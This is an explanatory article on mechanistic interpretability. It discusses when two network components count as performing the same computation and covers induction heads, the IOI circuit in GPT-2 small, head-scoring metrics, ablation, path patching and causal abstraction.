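# Functional equivalence as the minimal criterion for two network components performing the same computation

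## Circuits, and the question of when two of them are the same

Two parts of neural networks are functionally equivalent when they do the same thing, relative to a stated test, set of inputs and tolerance. The notion belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers in that field often say that two networks contain "the same" circuit, although the parts involved sit in different places and have different weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025), proposes that this claim requires, at a minimum, that the parts satisfy the same functional definition, which means they pass the same test of what they do, wherever they sit and whatever their weights.

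Trott illustrates the problem with an imagined finding in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a general-audience essay. A researcher studies Pythia-14m, a small language model with six layers of four attention heads each, and concludes that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 track which adjectives belong to which noun. If somebody trains the same network again from different random starting weights, there is no reason to expect head 2 of layer 4 to do that job, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott calls each trained network a model instance, fixed by its architecture, initial weights and training data. The finding about head 2 may be correct for one model instance and still be no guide to the next, so anything that does carry over must be something other than the head's number.

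### Transformers, heads and circuits

Pythia and GPT-2 are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Layers influence one another by writing to it and reading from it, and the stream itself does no processing.

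Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update, leaving out a normalisation step, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

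where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once that layer's attention part has written to it. After the last layer the model converts the stream into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a higher logit means that the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working side by side. At each token a head computes a query, and it compares this query with a key computed at every token so far. The better the match, the more the head "attends" to that token. It then carries information from the tokens it attends to back to the current one. For the token at position $i$, the head's output is

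$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention from position $i$ to position $j$, $x_j$ is the residual stream at $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves from them.

The numbering of heads within an attention layer is arbitrary because the layer adds up their outputs. Swapping all the weights of head 1 with those of head 2 leaves the sum unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. Layer numbers are less arbitrary, since a head receives input only from earlier layers.

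A component is a part of a network that researchers can study on its own, such as an attention head, a neuron or a feed-forward layer. A circuit is a subgraph of components and connections that accounts for the network's behaviour on a given task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) mapped a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

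### The induction circuit

A much smaller circuit, with two heads, can show how components work together. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) give "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ..." as an example of text the circuit handles. Here, each word counts as one token.

In an early layer, a previous-token head (also called a 1-back head) attends from each token to the one before it. At the first "sat", it attends to "cat" and adds information about "cat" to the residual stream. The stream at that position now encodes both the current token, "sat", and the previous one, "cat". In a later layer, an induction head operates at the second "cat", the last token so far. Its query matches positions whose preceding token was "cat". The key at "sat" fits because the previous-token head wrote that information there. The induction head therefore attends to "sat"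 and copies it, raising its logit and making the model more likely to continue with "sat". When the last token is the second "sat", the same steps favour "on".

The order of the two heads matters because, without the first, the stream at "sat" and the stream at the second "cat" share no information that could produce a match. The stripped-down transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) therefore has two attention layers with one head each, and no feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues also checked that the mechanism doesn't depend on familiar phrases by giving a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence of the current token.

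### Ablation, path patching and faithfulness

Where a head attends suggests what it does, and researchers test this by intervening on the head. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with an uninformative value, to see what changes. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating an equal number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect, so the damage was specific to induction heads.

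Ablation sometimes changes a behaviour instead of removing it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish induction heads that copy single tokens from those that copy whole words or concepts. When they ablated the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

The choice of replacement value matters too. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a baseline. They instead replaced outputs with their average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name is in a certain position, but not which name it is. An average over the original IOI sentences would also have kept the information that one name occurs twice, since this is true of all of them.

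Ablation cuts off a component's output to every receiver, while path patching isolates a single route. The researcher runs the model on an original sentence and on an altered one with random names, then reruns the original while feeding chosen receivers the value that the sending head produced on the altered sentence. All other receivers get the normal value, and the layers after the chosen receivers recompute as usual. If performance drops sharply, that route mattered. Wang and colleagues used path patching to look for the first half of the induction circuit inside their larger one. They patched routes into the keys of the induction heads and found two heads with a significant effect, both attending mainly to the previous token.

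Faithfulness measures how well the whole circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. To assess this, Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 for the full model. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, achieving 87% of the model's performance.

That is a good score, but it doesn't single out one circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copy the correct name to the output, the score dropped by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one. It failed only under a stricter test, in which they removed further heads from both the circuit and the model and compared their behavior. The full circuit failed the hardest version of this test. So two different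 subgraphs of one network can both pass for "the" circuit. Faithfulness also depends on the test sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that the score of one IOI circuit in GPT-2 changes sign between sentences with two people and sentences with three.

### Why it matters whether findings carry over

Mapping a circuit like this takes a lot of work, which raises the question of whether the result applies to other models. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary check on GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model they had studied. Again only a few heads acted directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names, so the description of the smaller model did not apply unchanged.

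The hope that findings transfer is older than the work on language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated it as the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A feature, for them, is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, that responds to some property of the input.) They studied image classifiers and had found neurons that detect curves in four different architectures, but they acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal. They also noted that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies might respond to nearly the same pictures, so a researcher who compared only their responses could mistake them for one feature. They wanted a demonstration that the same features form in many models, with the same structure of weights between them, which is a much stricter standard than Trott's.

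Olah and colleagues wrote that if the hypothesis holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and consult it for each new model. If it is mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to pick a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year."

Barez and colleagues now split the universality hypothesis in two. Weak universality means that models converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even if they encode them differently. Strong universality means that their internal representations also converge. They find support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. The strong form has less support, and much of it comes from similarity measures whose results have proved fragile. An analysis of the IOI circuit in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are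 Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) fits the weak form, because individual components changed over training and between model sizes while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

### Five axes of correspondence

The universality hypothesis does not specify what makes two circuits "analogous". Neuroscientists have a similar problem, since no two brains are alike. They compare cells in several respects, such as gene expression, wiring, timing and presumed function. Trott borrows this approach and proposes five axes of correspondence, or ways circuits in two models can match. In the example claims below, X and Y stand for any two functions.

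| Axis | What would match | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do | Heads performing X exist in every model studied |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | Heads performing X emerge after 2 billion tokens of training text |
| Positional | Their layer, or their relative depth | Heads performing X lie halfway up the network |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | Heads performing X sit in the layer right after heads performing Y |
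| Configurational | The geometry of their weights or activations | Heads performing X occupy one region of weight space |

According to Trott, induction heads match on four axes: function, timing, relative position and their relation to previous-token heads. Trott knows of no study that has examined the fifth.

The thesis concerns the first row, function. Trott calls it "the minimal standard" for asserting circuit identity, and "probably the only strictly necessary axis" for saying that two circuits implement the same function. The other four axes add information, and perhaps confidence. Two circuits that pass the same functional test and also emerge at the same point in training seem more alike than two that only pass the test. But a difference in timing would not refute the claim that they do the same thing, just as it does not in evolution, where different organisms often develop the same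 ability by different means.

How plausible functional equivalence is as a minimal criterion for sameness depends on whether "the same" applies to functions, computations or circuits. Two components have the same function when they satisfy the same functional definition. They perform the same computation when they also get from input to output by the same steps. Two circuits are the same circuit when their components and connections match part for part.

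Functional equivalence is, more or less by definition, the criterion for two components having the same function. It is also plausible as a minimal criterion for their performing the same computation, since components that take the same steps on the same inputs ought to pass the same tests. But passing the same tests does not show that two components take the same steps, and the IOI circuit contains an example within a single model. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend instead to the token after the first "John", which they find with the help of previous-token heads. Wang and colleagues assign both groups the same role, signalling to later heads that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared, so a test of that signal alone would not distinguish them.

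The thesis is least secure for "same circuit". Olah and colleagues wanted to see the same structure of weights in each model, and for anyone who uses the phrase in that sense, a shared function is a small part of the claim. Matching structure also does not guarantee matching function. The induction heads in the IOI circuit rely on previous-token heads in the usual way, and they behave as induction heads should on repeated random tokens. But in the IOI task, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to a position in the sentence, not as a prediction of the next token. Whether these heads have "the same function" as other induction heads depends on whether function is defined only by a head's own behaviour or also by how the rest of the network uses its output.

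## How the function of an attention head is defined and measured

To apply a functional criterion to attention heads, researchers usually sort the heads of one model by the job each does, then define a score for each job that they can compute for any head in any model. Wang and colleagues did both for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and later work reuses many of their head classes and tests.

### The jobs in the IOI circuit

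Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names. Every name, place and object was one token long, so the sentences lined up position by position. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, examines the prompts on which GPT-2 small fails.

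One simple way to solve the task is to find all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit carries out this procedure, and they sort its 26 heads into seven classes. The table uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Number of heads | Where they attend | Job |
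|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | From the first "and" to the "John" before it | Pass information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | 4 | From the second "John" to the "and" after the first | Send the same signal, with the help of the previous-token heads |
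| S-inhibition heads | 4 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Steer the name-mover heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Varies from head to head | Copy the name if the name-mover heads are missing |

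The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here John. These heads carry the signal about the repeated name to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads. The name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59. The negative name-mover heads make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the penalty when a prediction is wrong.

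Wang and colleagues assigned these functions by working backwards from the logits. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each stage, they looked at where the heads attend and designed experiments to test the functions they suspected.

The S-inhibition heads needed the most work, because their outputs might carry either the name that the name-mover heads should avoid or its position. Wang and colleagues inserted the heads' outputs from altered sentences into runs on the originals. When the altered sentences had random names in the same positions, the logit difference between the right and wrong name fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the original names but swapped the first "John" and "Mary", it fell to −0.99, so "John", the wrong name, had the higher logit. Both kinds of information matter, but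 position matters more.

These descriptions of what heads do come from one task in one model. To look for the same functions elsewhere, researchers need tests that work without the original circuit. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues collected six such scores in an appendix to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, which followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models. Some of the scores measure where a head attends, others measure what its weights would write, and one measures how the model's predictions change when researchers remove part of the head's output.

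### Where a head looks

The simplest scores use only the attention pattern. For a previous-token head, the score is the average share of attention that goes to the token just before. Trott writes it, for a head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, as

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $i-1$. The sum starts at 2 because the first token has nothing before it. Suppose that a sentence has five tokens, and that from the second token on the head gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 of its attention to the preceding token. Then

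$$R_h = \frac{0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.8}{4} = 0.8$$

The attention shares at each position add up to 1, so on average this head directs 80% of its attention to the preceding token.

Whether a given score is high depends on the length of the text. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones gives the preceding token 1/2 of its attention at the second position, 1/3 at the third, and so on. That averages about 0.32 over five tokens but only about 0.04 over a hundred. A score of 0.3 would therefore be unremarkable on a very short sentence but high on a long text.

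The duplicate-token and induction scores need text that repeats. Wang and colleagues drew 100 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and then repeated the whole sequence. A shorter version with three tokens would be K P M K P M. At the second K, a previous-token head attends to the M just before it, a duplicate-token head attends to the first K, and an induction head attends to the first P, because P is what followed K last time. For a sequence of $L$ random tokens followed by its copy, the two new scores are

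$$\text{duplicate} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_h(i, i-L) \qquad \text{induction} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_h(i, i-L+1)$$

With $L = 100$, a duplicate-token head looks back 100 positions and an induction head looks back 99.

Random tokens contain no familiar phrases and hardly any names, so they are a fair test of whether the IOI classes apply outside the IOI task. The classes mostly do apply. The two previous-token heads in the circuit had the highest previous-token scores in the model. Two of the four induction heads were among the five heads with the highest induction scores, and two of the three duplicate-token heads were among the three with the highest duplicate-token scores.

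This test did not detect the remaining duplicate-token head, number 10 in the first layer. Wang and colleagues found that, on ordinary web text, this head attends strongly to the current token unless that token is a name that has already occurred, in which case it attends to the earlier occurrence. It therefore acts as a duplicate-token head for names, which a test on random tokens misses. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports similar cases in another model, GPT-J. Several heads attended as induction heads would on few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples of a task, but not on repeated random tokens.

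The induction score covers only part of the definition of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues admit that the term was at first rather vague, covering behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They wanted to study large models, whose weights are much harder to analyse, so they redefined induction heads purely by behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the attended token (copying). The induction score measures only prefix matching. Wang and colleagues checked copying separately by measuring how far each head's output pointed towards the correct next token, and the two high-scoring induction heads were among the 20 that contributed most.

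### What a head's weights would write

The information a head moves depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$, so its attention pattern doesn't show what that information is. The product of these two matrices, called the OV matrix, gives the output the head would produce if it put all its attention on a single token.

Wang and colleagues used a copy score to test whether name-mover heads copy the names they attend to. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, after the model's first feed-forward layer, and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix. They then converted the result into logits, as if it were the model's final output. The copy score is the proportion of 1,000 samples in which the original name was among the five highest logits. All three name-mover heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name-mover heads, they first flipped the sign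 of the OV matrix to test whether these heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. These heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

The succession score applies the same approach to successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Wednesday" after "Tuesday". Tigges and colleagues computed

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

where $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first feed-forward layer, $W_{OV}$ is the head's OV matrix and $W_U$ turns vectors into logits. Each row of $M$ belongs to an input token, and each entry in the row is the amount by which the head would raise one possible output token. In the row for "Tuesday", the entry for "Wednesday" has to beat the entries for all the other days, months and numbers in the test set. The succession score is the proportion of such pairs that the head gets right.

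These tests don't measure where a head attends, so a head could pass them without ever attending to a name. They are also approximate, because they include the output of only one layer, while the name-mover heads are in the last three layers of GPT-2 small, where the residual stream contains the output of many more. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured what the name-mover heads write on real IOI sentences. The more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

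### What changes when researchers intervene

Ablation and path patching test whether the rest of the model uses a head's output. The rest of the model did use the output of the two previous-token heads in the IOI circuit. The circuit's logit difference was 2.28 without one head, 1.75 without the other and 1.31 without both.

An ablation like this measures how much a head matters, but not which of the things it does is responsible. The score for copy suppression heads is meant to measure how much of a head's effect comes from copy suppression, which is attending to an earlier word that the model is already likely to predict and lowering its logit. In "All's fair in love and war", the model might be likely to predict "love" again after "and", and a copy suppression head would attend to "love" and lower its logit. Tigges and colleagues take the score from McDougall and colleagues, who remove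 everything a head does except copy suppression and measure how much of its effect remains.

They do this in two parts. A head's output at "and" is a sum of contributions from the words it attends to. The researchers keep the contributions of the 5% of earlier words that the model is most inclined to predict at that point, and replace the others with their averages. From each contribution that remains, they keep only the part that lowers the logit of the very word it came from. They then compare the model's predictions before and after, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are (zero means identical). As a baseline, they also replace the head's whole output with its average. The score is

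$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{CSPA}}}{D_{\text{MA}}}$$

where $D_{\text{CSPA}}$ is the average change when only copy suppression remains and $D_{\text{MA}}$ is the average change when nothing specific to the input remains. If these were 0.02 and 0.10, the score would be 0.8, and copy suppression would account for 80% of what the head does. But the score is a ratio, so a head that hardly affects the model can still score highly.

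### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose a head always gives all its attention to the previous token. It scores 1 on Trott's formula, the highest possible value. Its output at position $i$ is $W_O W_V x_{i-1}$, the previous token's residual stream multiplied by the OV matrix. If $W_V$ is zero after training, the head still scores 1, but it adds a vector of zeros to the residual stream at every position, so ablating it doesn't change the model's behavior.

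A head might write information, such as the identity of the previous token, in a form that no later component uses. A test of its weights would find a previous-token signal, but ablating the head would not change the model's output.

Both of these are previous-token heads if the functional definition is "attends to the previous token", but neither is if the definition is "gives later components information about the previous token". Trott says that attention patterns are necessary but not sufficient for establishing that a head has this function.

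Ablation can't replace a test of what a head does, because a head can matter to a model and have nothing to do with previous tokens. If ablating a head has no effect, the result is still inconclusive, because other heads sometimes take over from a missing one. The result also depends on the task, since a head that makes no difference to IOI sentences may make a large difference to something else.

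### Where to draw the line

All of these scores vary by degree, but a head either has or lacks a label such as "previous-token head" or "name-mover head", so someone has to choose a cut-off for applying each label.

Tigges and colleagues first used path patching to find heads that affect the logits directly, then classified these as name-mover or copy suppression heads if the relevant score was above 10%. For induction and duplicate-token heads, which were more spread out, they only required an above-average score, and they confirmed the result by looking at the heads' attention patterns. They acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that comparisons between checkpoints are still informative because they applied the same thresholds throughout training.

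A 10% cut-off is low, since an average head in GPT-2 small had a negative copy score of 12%. The Pythia models may differ, but the path patching probably excluded many of the irrelevant heads, and the cut-off would probably let in too many if used alone.

Another option is to rank the heads by score. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, count the top 2% of heads in each model as its induction heads. This cut-off adapts to each model, but it can't establish whether two models contain the same kind of head, because every model will turn out to have induction heads, however low their scores. Yin and Steinhardt ran into this problem with function-vector heads. Scores for these heads were very low in their smallest model, which has 48 heads, and they suggest that it may be too small to develop any, yet the ranking still selects one. To support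 a claim that a function exists in several models, researchers need a fixed cut-off that a model could fail to reach, or other evidence that the top heads perform that function.

Heads that behave differently can also have the same average score. A previous-token score of 0.5 could come from a head that gives half its attention to the previous token at every position, or from one that gives it full attention at half the positions and none at the others. The second head might be following a rule that the score doesn't show.

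### Heads with more than one function

A head can pass a test for one function and also perform others. On repeated random tokens, most of the name-mover and backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small raised the logit of the next token in the sequence, while the negative name-mover heads lowered it. Such text contains hardly any names, so "name mover" describes only what these heads do on IOI sentences.

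The description of the negative name-mover heads changed as researchers learned more about them. Wang and colleagues named the heads after their effect on a single task, IOI, and could only guess at their purpose. McDougall and colleagues later described copy suppression as a general function of such heads, as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) recounts. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression hurts performance on IOI because the heads suppress the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that it helps in the Pythia models, where both names are already strong candidates when the heads act, and the heads suppress the name that has occurred more often, which is the wrong one. The heads therefore do opposite things in the two models if a researcher defines their function by its effect on IOI, but the same thing if the researcher uses the copy suppression score.

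The term "induction head" has similarly come to cover several kinds of head. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) lists heads that copy whole words, heads that extract relations between words, and heads that work on abstract variables, all of which researchers have described as kinds of induction head. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* adds heads that match on a feature of a token's class. Some of these heads may do well on repeated random tokens and some may not, so the term identifies a single function only if the researcher also says which test they used.

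### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

A head can also score highly but contribute little to the behaviour researchers want to explain. The best-studied case is the dispute over in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to do better on later parts. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. They had causal evidence for small models, where they could ablate the heads, but mostly correlational evidence for large ones.

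The main rival explanation involves function-vector heads. When a prompt contains a few pairs of opposites, the outputs of certain heads together form a vector that represents the task. Researchers can add this function vector to the model's activations on a prompt without such pairs, and the model will start producing opposites.

To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt start with prompts that contain ten correct examples of a task and record each head's average output, $\bar{a}$. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer show what the task is. Finally, they run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, replace one head's output with $\bar{a}$, and see whether the model moves towards the correct answer $y$:

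$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. If restoring a single head's output largely recovers the correct answer, that head carries information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function-vector score, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score.

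This correlation makes a simple ablation misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on few-shot tasks fell further than when they removed random heads. But some of these induction heads also had high function-vector scores, so they repeated the experiment and left the top function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads in place still reduced accuracy a lot. They conclude that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning, especially in larger models, and that earlier studies had credited induction heads with the effects of heads that perform both functions.

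Earlier results looked different partly because researchers measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models got larger. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison on three other models and also found that removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot accuracy, while removing induction heads did more harm to the prediction of later tokens.

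## Same output, same role or same algorithm

A score can show that heads in two models both attend to the previous token. Whether the heads do the same thing depends on how much has to match. They might produce the same output, play the same role in a larger circuit, or carry out the same algorithm, meaning they go through the same intermediate steps.

| Standard | What has to match | What can still differ |
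|---|---|---|
| Same output | The result for each input in a stated set | The steps in between, and the results for other inputs |
| Same role | What the component contributes to the rest of its circuit | How the component works internally |
| Same algorithm | The intermediate steps, at a stated level of detail | The weights and positions of the parts that carry out the steps |

Cognitive scientists draw similar distinctions when they compare minds with computers. David Marr separated what a system computes from the algorithm it uses, and both from the hardware that runs the algorithm. Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places mechanistic interpretability at Marr's algorithmic level, between individual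 weights and observable behaviour. Marr and Pylyshyn were comparing whole systems, so neither scheme has a separate category for the role of a part within a system.

### Same output, on some inputs and within some tolerance

Let $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ be what a researcher measures in two models on the input $x$, such as an attention score or the probability of a certain word. The two are equivalent on a set of inputs $S$, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

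$$d(f(x), g(x)) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in S$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance, such as the difference between two probabilities. The researcher has to choose $S$, $\varepsilon$ and $d$, and the verdict can change with each of them.

Two components that agree on $S$ may disagree on other inputs. The functions $x$ and $x^2$ agree if $S$ contains only 0 and 1, but they give 2 and 4 when $x$ is 2. In a more realistic case, the duplicate-token head for names in GPT-2 small would probably look like a current-token head on random text.

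The choice of inputs can even reverse a trend in how often models agree. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) measured how often two image classifiers put an image in the same class. The classifiers had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that cause a wrong answer. On ordinary images, more robust models agreed with each other less often. The paper also used "inverted" images, made by adjusting a picture until one model represented it almost as it did a target picture from another class. An inverted image contains the features of the target that this model relies on. On these images, more robust models agreed more often.

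Another problem is that equivalence within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose that heads in three models have previous-token scores of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and that the tolerance is 0.10. The head with 0.50 is equivalent to each of the others, but those two differ by 0.20 and so are not equivalent to each other. If a researcher compares each model in a series only with the next larger one, every neighbouring pair may pass even though the heads in the smallest and largest models have very different scores.

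A fixed cut-off avoids this. If a previous-token head is any head that scores at least 0.45, all heads that pass belong to one group. But this groups a head that scores 0.46 with one that scores 0.99, and separates it from one that scores 0.44.

### Heads that write in different coordinates

The definition above needs a distance between $f(x)$ and $g(x)$, but the distance between the raw outputs of heads in two different models isn't meaningful. A head's output is a vector in the residual stream, and the directions used to represent information there differ between models. One model might mark plural nouns with the vector (1, 0), and another with (0, 1). Later components in each model have learned to read the direction that model uses, so the two heads may have exactly the same effect even though their outputs are at right angles.

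The same problem would arise with two copies of a single model. Leaving aside the normalisation step, a researcher can rotate a model's whole residual stream without changing its behaviour. If $Q$ is the rotation, every component now writes $Qv$ where it used to write $v$, and every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream becomes $WQ^{-1}$. What the reader gets is

$$WQ^{-1}Qv = Wv$$

exactly as before. The original and the rotated copy behave identically on every input, but a direct comparison of their heads' outputs would find large differences. If the residual streams of two models have different widths, a direct comparison isn't even possible.

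Researchers therefore give both models the same texts and compare quantities that don't depend on the coordinates. These include where each head attends, how much it raises or lowers the logits of certain words, and how much the model's performance drops without it. Comparing logits requires words that are tokens in both models.

It is also possible to compare the vectors themselves after allowing for a change of coordinates. Klabunde and colleagues did this with several measures, one of which looks for the rotation or reflection that brings two sets of vectors as close together as possible:

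$$\min_{Q} \lVert RQ - R' \rVert$$

Each row of $R$ and $R'$ is one model's internal state on one input. Other measures allow any linear transformation, so more pairs of models count as alike.

But a close match between internal states doesn't guarantee the same output. On one large set of photographs, three of the four similarity measures that Klabunde and colleagues used were higher for images where the models disagreed than where they agreed. The researchers traced the disagreements to the final layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of class. When they retrained that layer, the models' predictions became more alike.

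### Same role

Two components have the same role if they make the same contribution to the rest of their circuits. Path patching is a natural test of this.

Two heads can play the same role using different algorithms, as the duplicate-token and induction heads do in the IOI circuit. The induction heads in that circuit use the same algorithm as those that predict repeated text, but play a different role.

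The two standards do overlap at the scale of a circuit, because a head's role is a step in its circuit's algorithm. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads carry out the step of discarding the repeated name. To show that another model uses the same algorithm, a researcher would have to find a part of that model that does the same, though it needn't be four heads, or even attention heads.

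### Same algorithm

To test whether a network carries out a certain algorithm, researchers can use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is an accurate simplification of a more detailed one. The algorithm is the simple model, a set of variables that each depend on earlier ones. The network is the detailed model, and the researcher proposes an alignment, which assigns a group of neurons to each variable.

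The main test is an interchange intervention. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, and records the state of the chosen neurons while the network runs on the source. She then runs the network on the base, but sets those neurons to their recorded state. She makes the corresponding substitution in the algorithm and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

For example, a left-first program for adding three numbers computes $p = a + b$ and then $p + c$, while a right-first program computes $q = b + c$ and then $a + q$. Their answers are always the same, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them, but replacing an intermediate value with one from another run can. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7). In the left-first program, $p$ is 9 on the source, and inserting this value into the run on the base gives 9 + 3 = 12.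 In the right-first program, $q$ is 12 on the source, and inserting it gives 1 + 12 = 13.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers and some of its neurons seem to store an intermediate sum. If the network answers 12 after the interchange, those neurons behave like $p$ rather than $q$. One pair of inputs isn't enough, though, because different algorithms can give the same answer by chance. For example, with (4, 5, 6) as the source, both programs give 12.

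In notation close to that of *PLOT* (2026), which presents a method for finding the neurons that match a variable, the requirement is

$$N\big(x_b;\, \mathrm{do}(h \leftarrow h(x_s))\big) = A\big(x_b;\, \mathrm{do}(z \leftarrow z(x_s))\big)$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, $x_b$ the base and $x_s$ the source. The neurons $h$ on the left and the variable $z$ on the right are both set to the values they take on the source. *Parasite Features* (2026) explains that the strictest definition, constructive abstraction, requires the equation to hold for every pair of inputs. A less strict measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. If the base and the source are always the same input, the substitution changes nothing, and this measure only compares ordinary outputs.

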